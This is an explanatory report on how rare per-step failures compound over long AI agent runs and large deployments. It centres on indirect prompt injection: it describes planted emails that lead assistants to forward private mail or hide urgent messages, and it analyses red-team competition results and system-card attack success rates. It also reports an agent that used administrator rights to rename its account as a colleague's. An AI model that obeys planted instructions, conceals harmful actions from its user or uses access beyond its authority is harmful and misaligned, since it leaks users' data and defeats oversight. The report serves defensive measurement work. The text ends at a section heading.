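# How small failure rates per step add up over long AI agent runs and many deployments

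## How do small chances of failure add up over steps and runs?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses outside tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a code editor, to carry out a task for a person. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes agents in similar terms. An agent repeatedly reads something (a message, a web page, the output of a command), acts on it, and reads the result. One cycle of reading and acting is a step. The steps of one task, from the request to the last action, make up a run, which researchers also call a trajectory. All the runs of one model or product over a stated period, such as every task a company's assistant handles in a month, make up a fleet.

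An agent run can have thousands of steps, and a fleet of agents can complete millions of runs, so a failure that is very unlikely at any one step has many chances to happen. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide what counts as a failure and whether one failure makes another more likely.

### An assistant that reads and sends email

Suppose an assistant can read and send its owner's email. Every morning the owner asks for a summary of anything urgent, and the assistant opens forty new messages, one per step, then writes the summary. Anyone who knows the owner's address could send a message with hidden instructions to collect sensitive mail and forward it to the sender. The assistant may obey, because the model has no clear boundary between instructions it should follow and data it should only read.

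This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious text. Kai Greshake and colleagues gave an early account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Each time the agent reads planted content counts as an exposure. If the agent then does what the attacker wanted, the exposure becomes a compromise.

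The Frontier Model Forum uses nearly the same email example. It explains that the theft is possible because the agent can read text from strangers, access private data, and send messages out. An assistant that lacks any one of these abilities cannot leak the mailbox in this way, but it is less useful, so many agents have all three.

### Errors, failed tasks and compromises

An agent "failure" can mean several different events, and the rate of one is weak evidence about the rates of the others. An ordinary error is a mistake that no attacker caused. For example, the assistant might read "Thursday" as "Tuesday", and perhaps correct this when a later message mentions the date. A failed task is a run that ends without delivering what the owner asked for. In a compromise, the agent has served an attacker, though the summary the owner sees may still be perfectly good.

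*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions using terms from dependable computing. It defines an error as a deviation in the system's state and a failure as a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. A malformed command that the agent repairs is only an error, while an unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure regardless of the final answer. The paper also separates completing a task from completing it within policy, which also requires that the agent had authority for every action it took.

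An agent can be compromised without the user seeing any sign of it in the output. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a user who asks an agent for urgent emails when the inbox contains a fake marketing email with planted instructions. If the attack succeeds, the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise ordinary-looking summary. The user then has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

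An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for a reply until the run ended. The task failed, and the agent had altered a user directory it had no authority to change. This run would be missing from a count of compromises, and a count of failed tasks would include it but not the theft of the mailbox.

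The number of steps in the same run depends on what counts as a step. The agent took 98 actions, but only two of them, renaming the account and misdirecting the message, changed anything outside the agent. Errors can also make a run longer, since repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. The chance of failure and the number of opportunities for failure must refer to the same unit, so a chance per document has to be combined with a number of documents.

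### The formula for independent steps

Let p be the chance of failure at one step and n the number of steps. One step goes well with chance 1 − p. If the failures are independent, so that knowing one has occurred does not change the chance of another, the chances of success multiply, and all n steps go well with chance (1 − p)^n. Everything else is a run with at least one failure:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

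When p is small, 1 − e^(−np) is a simpler approximation of the chance of at least one failure in n steps. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is slightly below −p because the logarithm's curve lies under its tangent line. Multiplying by n and exponentiating gives (1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−np), the bound that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives for chains of reasoning steps. The approximation therefore slightly understates the risk. At p = 1% and 100 steps, it gives 63.2%, while the exact figure is 63.4%.

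A run is as likely to fail as to succeed when (1 − p)^n = 1/2, where p is the chance of failure per step and n is the number of steps. For small p, this gives n ≈ ln 2/p ≈ 0.69/p. At a 1% chance of failure per step, that is about 69 steps, and Wang and colleagues give the same figure. At 1 in 10,000 it is about 6,900 steps, and at 1 in a million about 693,000.

| Chance of failure per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps |
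|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63.2% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The same few values recur along the diagonals because the chance of failure depends almost entirely on the product np. An agent that errs a tenth as often per step can therefore run for ten times as many steps at the same risk. While np is well below 1, the chance of a failure is almost exactly np, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubles the risk. At np = 1 the chance is about 63%, and at np = 10 the chance of a run with no failures is only about 1 in 22,000.

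The calculation applies both to the steps in a run and to the runs in a fleet. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step and its task takes 5,000 steps, the expected number of failures, np, is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is about 39%. If a much safer agent has a one in a million chance of being compromised over an entire run, then over a million runs np is 1. The chance of at least one compromise is then about 63%, made up of a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. If the agent is an email assistant, the risk is negligible for the owner of a single mailbox, but the company that operates the assistant should expect about one compromise per million runs.

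### Where the formula comes from

Engineers met this problem in rockets. Lusser's law, named after the German engineer Robert Lusser, states that if a system needs every part and the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Such parts are said to be "in series". Accounts of the law's origin differ. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), Lusser joined Wernher von Braun's wartime group as a consultant after the first ten V-1 missiles had all failed despite high-quality parts. *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) describes the V-1 as the rival of von Braun's rocket, places the demonstration of the law later, in Huntsville, Alabama, and adds that the law probably rests on somebody else's earlier work on the V-1.

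*Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a 1952 RAND Corporation paper, shows that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 60% of the time, and that one with 300 such components succeeds 5% of the time. Piloted aircraft of the day aborted about 5% of their missions, which people found acceptable. The paper calculates that to match that rate, each component could fail 1% of the time in a missile with five components, but only 0.1% of the time in one with 50.

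The law can also give badly wrong predictions when the assumed failure rates are wrong. According to Jones, Lusser announced on the basis of his calculations that the Apollo programme's plan to reach the Moon would fail. Analysts had assumed component failure rates that were too high, so the calculated chance of success was tiny, and NASA responded by giving less weight to numerical reliability analysis. Errors in the individual rates compound when many rates are multiplied together. If each of 300 components is 99.9% reliable but an analyst assumes 99%, the calculated chance of success is 5%, while the true chance is 74%.

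The series model fits some agent failures better than others. A missile cannot replace a failed valve in flight, but an agent can notice a wrong date and correct it, so the series formula can overstate how often ordinary errors make a task fail. The formula fits compromises better. Once the assistant has forwarded the mailbox, careful work in later steps cannot undo it, so the relevant measure is the chance that it happens at least once.

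The assumption that steps fail independently is the weaker one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built from chains of dependent subtasks, one model passed 72.7% of 20-part chains, compared with about 35% expected under independence, though part of the gap may come from how the test grades chains. A version of the formula is exact even when steps are dependent. It replaces the fixed p with the hazard at each step, which is the chance that a run fails at that step given that it has not failed before, and multiplies together one minus the hazard for every step. Using it requires knowing how the hazard changes over a run.

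### What holds without independence

The expected number of failures in a run is the sum of the chances of failure at each step, whether or not the steps fail independently. For n steps, that is np if every step has the same chance p of failing, and p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ if the chances differ. Each step can be given a counter that equals 1 if the step fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average value of a counter is the chance of failure at that step, and the number of failures in the run is the sum of the counters. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the counters are correlated.

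The chance of at least one failure can never exceed the expected number of failures, because whenever anything fails, the count is at least 1. This upper limit is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. The chance also cannot be lower than the chance of failure at the riskiest step. For 5,000 steps that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is therefore between 0.01% and 50%. If the steps fail independently, it is 39%. In the 1952 missile budget, fifty parts with a 0.1% chance of failure each give the missile at most a 5% chance of failure, however the parts' failures are related. The upper limit is informative only when the expected number of failures is below 1, since no probability can exceed 1 anyway.

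If each run's chance of failure stays the same, dependence between runs changes only how the failures are spread. In the earlier fleet of a million runs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of compromise, the expected number of compromises is one, however they cluster.

| How the compromises fall | Expected number | Chance of at least one | Average number when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never more than one | 1 | 100% | 1 |
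| Independently | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| In blocks of 1,000 runs, each block failing as one | 1 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| In all runs at once | 1 | 0.0001% | 1 million |

The lower rows describe common-cause failures, in which one shared flaw or input produces many failures together. An operator of such a fleet would see no failures for a very long time, but this wouldn't show that the average rate was lower, because many failures would occur together on a rare bad day. How much this clustering matters depends on the harm. For example, a thousand mailboxes leaked in one afternoon could overwhelm the people who have to respond, who would otherwise receive the same number of separate complaints over a year.

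If the error rate at each step stays the same, positively correlated errors make a clean run more likely than independent errors do. Suppose each of two steps fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If the steps always fail together, both succeed 90% of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on the reliability of long-running agents, argues that positive correlation pushes the chance of a clean run below the independent figure, which cannot be right unless the error rate per step also changes. Long runs can do worse than independence predicts, for instance when a first mistake raises the chance of a second, but the cause is then the higher error rate at the later steps.

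### Four factors behind the number of compromises

Because expected counts add up regardless of dependence, the expected number of compromises in a fleet splits into four factors:

expected compromises = runs × documents read per run × share of documents that are hostile × chance that a hostile document succeeds

Here, "document" means anything the agent reads, including emails, web pages and tool results. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant carries out a million runs a month and reads 200 documents in each, or 200 million in total. If 1 document in 100,000 is hostile, the assistant reads 2,000 hostile documents a month. If 1 in 100 of those succeeds, it is compromised 20 times a month, even though the risk is only 1 in 10 million per document and 1 in 50,000 per run. Halving the number of runs, the documents per run, the share of documents that are hostile or the share of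 attacks that succeed would halve the total.

Security tests measure the last factor, the chance that an attack succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues found success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%, depending on the model, which would mean between 10 and 170 compromises a month in the invented fleet. They present these results as an upper bound on what a single attack can do, not as real-world frequencies, because their attackers could see the whole conversation before writing the planted text. Every attempt in such a test exposes the agent to an attack, so the test doesn't measure the third factor, how much of an agent's ordinary reading is hostile. That factor depends largely on attackers, who will probably plant more text as agents become more worth hijacking.

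The formula is exact if all four factors describe the same fleet, because each factor is a ratio whose denominator cancels against the quantity before it. Averaging a factor over the wrong unit can give a wrong result. Suppose half of all runs read 10 internal documents, none of them hostile, and the other half read 390 web pages, of which 1 in 10,000 is hostile. The average run reads 200 documents, and the hostile share averaged across runs is 1 in 20,000. Multiplying these gives 0.01 exposures per run, but the true figure is 0.0195, nearly double, because the runs that read more documents also have a higher share of hostile ones. The hostile share has to be calculated over all readings, so a planted page that 5,000 runs open counts 5,000 times.

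## How often does a hostile document or tool result mislead an agent?

Researchers estimate how often a hostile document misleads an agent by running repeated attacks and measuring the attack success rate, the share of attempts that compromise the agent. Each attempt takes place in a scenario, a test situation in which the task, the tools and the location of the planted text stay fixed while attackers vary the wording. Published rates for models released in 2026, without added safeguards, range from 0.2% to more than 30% per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a rate of 0.5% in one test and 31.5% in another, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

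### The Gray Swan competition

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, and from the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

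The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools for work such as online shopping, finance or home automation, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. Each attempt started in the middle of a task, after the agent had exchanged messages with a user. The attacker filled a gap in the agent's latest input, and the agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools before replying. The harmful action was always closely related to the task. For example, the attacker might have to get an agent that was fixing a bug to insert a security hole into the same code.

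To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent take the harmful action and keep it out of the agent's reply. A program checked the action, and a language model then graded the reply on up to three criteria, always including concealment. Every grade had to exceed 7 out of 10. Nine scenarios used only one of the two checks.

Because of the concealment rule, the published rates are lower than the rates at which agents did the harm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply passed the second check in 23.7% of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it performed the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions is the relevant one for a leaked mailbox, since the owner can't recall the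 mail even if the agent reports sending it.

The choice of denominator matters as much. Participants could try an attack and see the reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about 68,000 of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded, four times the share among all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure. This is roughly right if participants submitted whatever appeared to have worked.

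Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, followed by the smaller Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all 13 models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond score and attack success rate was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample that small. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

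| Kind of task | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

Some models don't follow the average ranking in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts, and Opus 4.5 failed in 1.1% and 0.6%. The low rate for coding may be due more to the test than to coding itself. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, while a language model or a set of prepared answers supplied many of the tool results in the other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios therefore looked more like the material developers use to train models to be safe.

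The confidence intervals are also too narrow for most uses. They are about as wide as they would be if every attempt were independent, but the tool-use attempts covered only 18 scenarios, and a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results. The rate in a new scenario, or against different attackers, could easily fall outside the interval.

### Rates for newer models

Gray Swan and its partners have since built a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models, drawn from a new round of 28 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July, gives success rates per attempt of 0.2% against Opus 5, 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include safeguards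 that lowered their rates.

Anthropic also reports three tests with stronger attackers. Two use Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through trial and error, with some human guidance. The third uses attacks by professional security testers on an agent that operates a web browser. All rates below are for models that reason at length before acting ("extended thinking") and have no added safeguards.

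| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 1,130 attacks, one attempt | 28 | – | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Coding, Shade | 40 | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Computer use, Shade | 14 | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Browser, professional testers | 129 | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% |

The lower three rows are success rates across all attempts, with many attempts per scenario, so they can hide large differences between scenarios. For computer use, the 0.54% rate represents 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All 15 came from one scenario, where the attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time, and none came from the other 13. An operator whose product resembled the vulnerable scenario would badly underestimate the danger by using the average.

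A model's resistance in one kind of work doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model, had a rate of 0.45% in the coding test and 29.7% in the browser test. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 had rates of 0.31% and 0.93%. Extended thinking has no consistent effect. Without it, Opus 4.8's rate was much higher in the coding test, at 17.44%, and much lower in the browser test, at 17.8%.

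OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a newer model. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, the share of attacked queries that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacker was GPT-Red, an automated system that OpenAI also used to train Astra to resist attacks, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with GPT-Red's methods.

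OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra on a larger set of 1,810 attacks, with some safeguards on. An attacker with fifteen attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds is no lower than the average chance for a single attempt and, by the union bound, no more than fifteen times as high. A single attempt therefore succeeds, on average, between about 0.6% and 8.5% of the time against Astra and between 1.8% and 27% of the time against Sol.

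Astra and Opus 5 can't be ranked on these numbers because the two companies used different versions of the benchmark. Sol's results show how much the version matters, since its rate over fifteen attempts was 20.0% on the set Anthropic used. Anthropic claims that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, has the best result of any Anthropic model on the Gray Swan benchmark.

OpenAI's card also describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse. The agent had a browsing task but no internet connection, and it could reach a simulated message board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. Sol followed those instructions 52% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. But a model that scores low on a general set of attacks, as Sol did at 3.1%,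 can still follow improper instructions about half the time in a particular situation.

### What the rates are conditional on

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least three reported attack success rates. In the competition, 0.5% of all attempted attacks on it succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues then took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them on all the models, and the rate for Opus 4.5 rose to 2.5%. On another Gray Swan benchmark, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Selecting attacks that had already worked clearly explains a good part of the difference, since it also raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8.5% to 45%. It may not explain all of it, because the benchmarks also differ in their scenarios and scoring.

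The competition's rates include rough drafts, which a real attacker has no reason to plant. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally fooled, at least half worked again, even on the more robust Claude and GPT models. Against Opus 4.5, a text that has worked once may therefore be about a hundred times as likely to succeed as the average attempt, at least in the exact situation it was written for. The success rate across a fleet depends on what share of hostile documents contain such a text. If one in twenty contained a text that works half the time, and the rest never worked, the rate would be 2.5%.

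Several other features of the tests, however, make the rates higher than an operator would see. In the browser test, Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack. The competitors knew the conversation so far, which tools the agent had used, and exactly which tool call they had to cause. A stranger who emails an assistant usually knows none of this. The stranger may have to guess what the owner will ask for and which other messages the agent will read, and planted text that works in one conversation may fail in another.

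Anthropic makes a similar argument about its tests with Shade, saying that real attackers typically don't know the deployment they are attacking and that repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody notices. This argument is good for a private system inside one company but weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can open an account, build an imitation of a victim's mailbox and rehearse there unseen. The attacker still has to guess the victim's instructions and data. How closely a test resembles real attacks therefore depends on how standard the product is.

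The competition also limited each attempt to a single turn, so attackers couldn't plant a series of texts that build on one another over a long task. The organisers ran most models without extended thinking and asked vendors to turn off the filters that some of them apply by default. The upper bound that Dziemian and colleagues claim applies only to single-turn attacks by people who know no more than the participants did, and it doesn't cover better attacks that nobody found in the three weeks.

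### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks lets researchers compare models under equal conditions, but the test gets easier over time. The attacks were written against older models, and developers can train newer ones to resist them. Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models, along with those on openly available models, to support work on robustness. If a later model does better on similar attacks, it may be more resistant in general or may have learned what such attacks look like, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

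An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the model does. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The attacker moves second* (2025), in which Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that such attacks can get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A rate of 0% on a fixed set of attacks means only that none of those attacks worked, and one designed later with the defence in mind may still succeed.

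The figures for Opus 4.8 fit this pattern. Its rate on the fixed set was 0.5%, while Shade succeeded about fourteen times as often in coding and the professional testers more than sixty times as often in the browser. The fixed-set rate alone would therefore make the model seem harder to mislead than it was in the other tests. The tests also used different tasks, so the attackers' ability to adapt may account for only part of the gap. Anthropic has retired an older benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, and OpenAI has retired two of its own, because their models had come close to perfect scores. Those scores were little help in predicting how the same models would fare against new attacks.

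A test called "adaptive" may not adapt to the model being tested. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade learned its attacks on an earlier set of models and then used them on the latest ones in the same scenarios. Part of Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 could therefore be due to Shade not having trained on Opus 5. This objection applies less to the computer-use test, where Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases and Opus 5's lead was just as large. Anthropic had also offered people rewards for attacking earlier models live and published the results, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it released the model.

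These figures come from companies that sell the products tested and choose which tests to publish. No outsider has repeated the browser test, which Anthropic built and ran itself. Unflattering figures deserve somewhat more trust. Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish a rate of 29.7% for Mythos 5, for example. The very low rates need more caution, because a weak attacker can produce a low rate even against a model that is easy to mislead.

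### How much of what agents read is hostile

Demonstrations of successful attacks prove that the danger is real, but like these tests, they don't show what share of files in ordinary folders contain hostile instructions. VentureBeat describes how the security firm PromptArmor put a file with hidden instructions into a folder that Anthropic's Cowork agent could read, and the agent sent private data to an outsider. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5.

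The number of successful attacks depends heavily on the share of documents that are hostile, which is unknown. For the invented fleet from the previous section, which reads 200 million documents a month, the table combines three assumed shares with three of the measured attack success rates: Opus 5 on the fixed set, Opus 5 in the browser, and Opus 4.8 in the browser.

| Assumed share of hostile documents | Hostile documents read per month | Compromises at 0.2% | Compromises at 3.7% | Compromises at 31.5% |
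|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | 400 | 7,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 74 | 630 |
| 1 in 10 million | 20 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 6 |

The attack success rates in the table differ by a factor of about 160, while the assumed shares of documents that are hostile differ by a factor of 10,000. Better tests of the model can't narrow the estimate very much unless that share is also measured. Even at the lowest attack success rate, an operator would expect one compromise a month if 1 document in 400,000 were hostile.

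The share of documents that are hostile will also differ greatly between sources. A well-known email address may receive many attacks while an obscure one receives none. On the web, an attacker needs a page that agents visit, or a place on someone else's page, such as a comment, review or advertisement. Anthropic points out that one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. A code package works similarly, since every agent that installs it may read the same file. The operator of a hostile tool server, an outside service that supplies an agent with tools and their results, controls every answer the server gives. For agents that use that server, the hostile share from that source can reach 100%, even if hardly any tool servers are hostile.

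A count of hostile pages in a web crawl, a bulk copy of many pages, would be only a rough guide to how often hostile text misleads agents, because it counts each page once. Planted text on one popular page can mislead more agents than thousands of hostile pages that no agent opens. A count of hostile packages in a software library has the same weakness unless it also records how often agents install each one.

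Hostile texts are also hard to find. A search for known phrases misses new wording and picks up harmless material, such as articles that quote examples of prompt injection. Automatic detectors can recognise more, but when hostile documents are rare, most of the documents they flag can be false alarms. Suppose that 1 document in 100,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches every hostile document but also flags 1 harmless document in 1,000. Among 100,000 documents, it will flag about 101, of which one is hostile. Counting every flagged document as hostile would overestimate the share a hundredfold, so a person would have to check them.

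A small sample can also make hostile documents look rarer than they are. If 1 document in 100,000 is hostile, a random sample of 100,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing none. Even an accurate count from one month may be a poor guide to the next, because planting text takes little effort and attackers can copy a working attack to many places within a day.

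## Does each new attempt by an attacker have the same chance of success?

An attacker whose planted text fails can usually try again. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula that applies to the steps of a run. Several published tests report success rates after one attempt and after many. The rate after many attempts is nearly always lower than the formula predicts, sometimes by more than half.

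### One attempt compared with many

Anthropic reports both figures for three models on the 2026 Gray Swan benchmark, and The Decoder reports them for Claude Opus 4.5 on an older benchmark.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted success | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
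| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Rounding can't explain the result for Sol, since any true rate between 3.05% and 3.15% gives a prediction of 37% or 38%. It matters much more for Opus 5, where a published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which puts the prediction between 2.2% and 3.7%. The reported 2.0% is below that range, but the shortfall could be as small as a tenth or as large as almost half. The rate also rests on very few successes (two, if Gray Swan ran each of its 1,130 attacks once), so luck alone could produce a gap of this size. The result for Opus 4.8 is somewhat better evidence, because rounding leaves its prediction between 6.5% and 7.9%, against a reported 5.5%.

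The Opus 4.5 figures cover the most attempts on a single model. The formula nearly matches them after 10 attempts but is far off after 100. However, these figures probably don't describe indirect injection alone. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 had two charts from this benchmark, one covering indirect injection and the other adding direct injection and jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get around a model's safety rules. The Decoder doesn't say which chart it used. In its later card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of only 16.5% against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, counting only indirect attacks and correcting grading errors.

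Grading errors can also create a false pattern. If the grader wrongly counts most replies in one scenario as successful attacks, the results look the same as if the model really were easy to mislead there.

### Successes cluster in a few scenarios

The same test can also yield two different rates: the share of attempts that succeeded, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In the Opus 5 coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If that rate had applied everywhere, each scenario would have had a 0.9944^200, or 32.5%, chance of withstanding all 200 attempts, and the attacker would have broken about 27 scenarios instead of the 13 it did break.

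The table repeats this calculation for other results in Anthropic's card. All are for models with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, predicted | Scenarios broken, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 40 | 23 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 27 | 13 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 24 | 8 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 14 | 7 |
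| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 9 | 1 |
| Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 126 | 81 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 41 | 11 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 12 | 9 |

Most of these gaps are too large to be luck. If every coding scenario had the same success rate, attackers would rarely have broken fewer than 21 of them for Opus 5. In computer use, all 15 successes against Opus 5 fell in one of the 14 scenarios, which had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of happening if the scenarios were equally weak. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 48 times in 11 scenarios, or more than 4 in 10 attempts, and never succeeded in the other 118 scenarios.

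Sonnet 5 in the browser is an exception. The 12 or so successful attacks on it were spread over 9 scenarios, which is close to what would happen if attacks had the same success rate in every scenario.

Earlier models show the same clustering. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.5, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 10% of the scenarios, while the formula predicts about 45%. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 also reports a browser test with 389 scenarios and 10 attempts at each. Against Opus 4.5, 6.4% of attempts succeeded, and attackers succeeded at least once in about 19% of the scenarios, compared with the 48% that the formula predicts.

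### How unequal rates lower the chance of a success

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and 1% of all attempts succeed. If the success rate is 1% in every scenario, each scenario has a 63.4% chance of being broken, so attackers break about six of the ten. If the rate is instead 10% in one scenario and zero in the other nine, the average rate is still 1% and the expected number of successes is still ten, but attackers break only one scenario because all the successes occur there.

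This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. The chance that a scenario withstands k attempts is (1 − p)^k. As a function of p, this curve bends upwards whenever k is at least 2. For such a curve, the average of the values is never lower than the value at the average:

average of (1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − average of p)^k

When attack success rates differ between scenarios, repeated attempts on a scenario are less likely to succeed at least once than they would be if every scenario had the average rate.

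The attempts within any one scenario may still be independent. But when an attacker doesn't know how hard a scenario is, each failure is evidence that it's a hard one, because failures are more common in hard scenarios. The attacker's best estimate of the next attempt's chance of success therefore falls, even though the true chance hasn't changed.

The effect appears only when the attacker makes repeated attempts in the same scenario. If each attempt were in a new scenario chosen at random, every attempt would have the average chance of success, and the simple formula would be exact. The formula is therefore more accurate for an attacker who sends one message to each of a thousand unrelated products than for one who sends a thousand messages to the same product.

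### Weak scenarios or repeated attacks

Successes might also cluster because attackers repeat themselves. Once Shade finds a text that works in a scenario, it may try close variants and succeed again. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from their data, so two attacks that differed by a comma counted as separate attempts. Automated tools can produce many such near-copies. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times.

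Weak scenarios and repeated attacks are hard to tell apart as explanations because they can produce the same totals. A second attacker would probably break the same scenario if it is weak, but might break a different one if the first attacker merely happened to find an attack text that worked there.

The evidence suggests that weak scenarios account for at least part of the clustering. Gray Swan removed duplicates from its 2026 benchmark, yet the attackers' success rate against Sol after 15 attempts was about half of what the formula predicts. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in computer use four times, with and without extended thinking and with and without safeguards, and attackers broke one of the 14 scenarios each time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it was the same scenario, but if it was, luck in finding an attack text that works is an unlikely explanation.

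The number of broken scenarios is somewhat noisy, since a single lucky success is enough for a scenario to count as broken. When Anthropic switched on safeguards for Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

### The beta-binomial model

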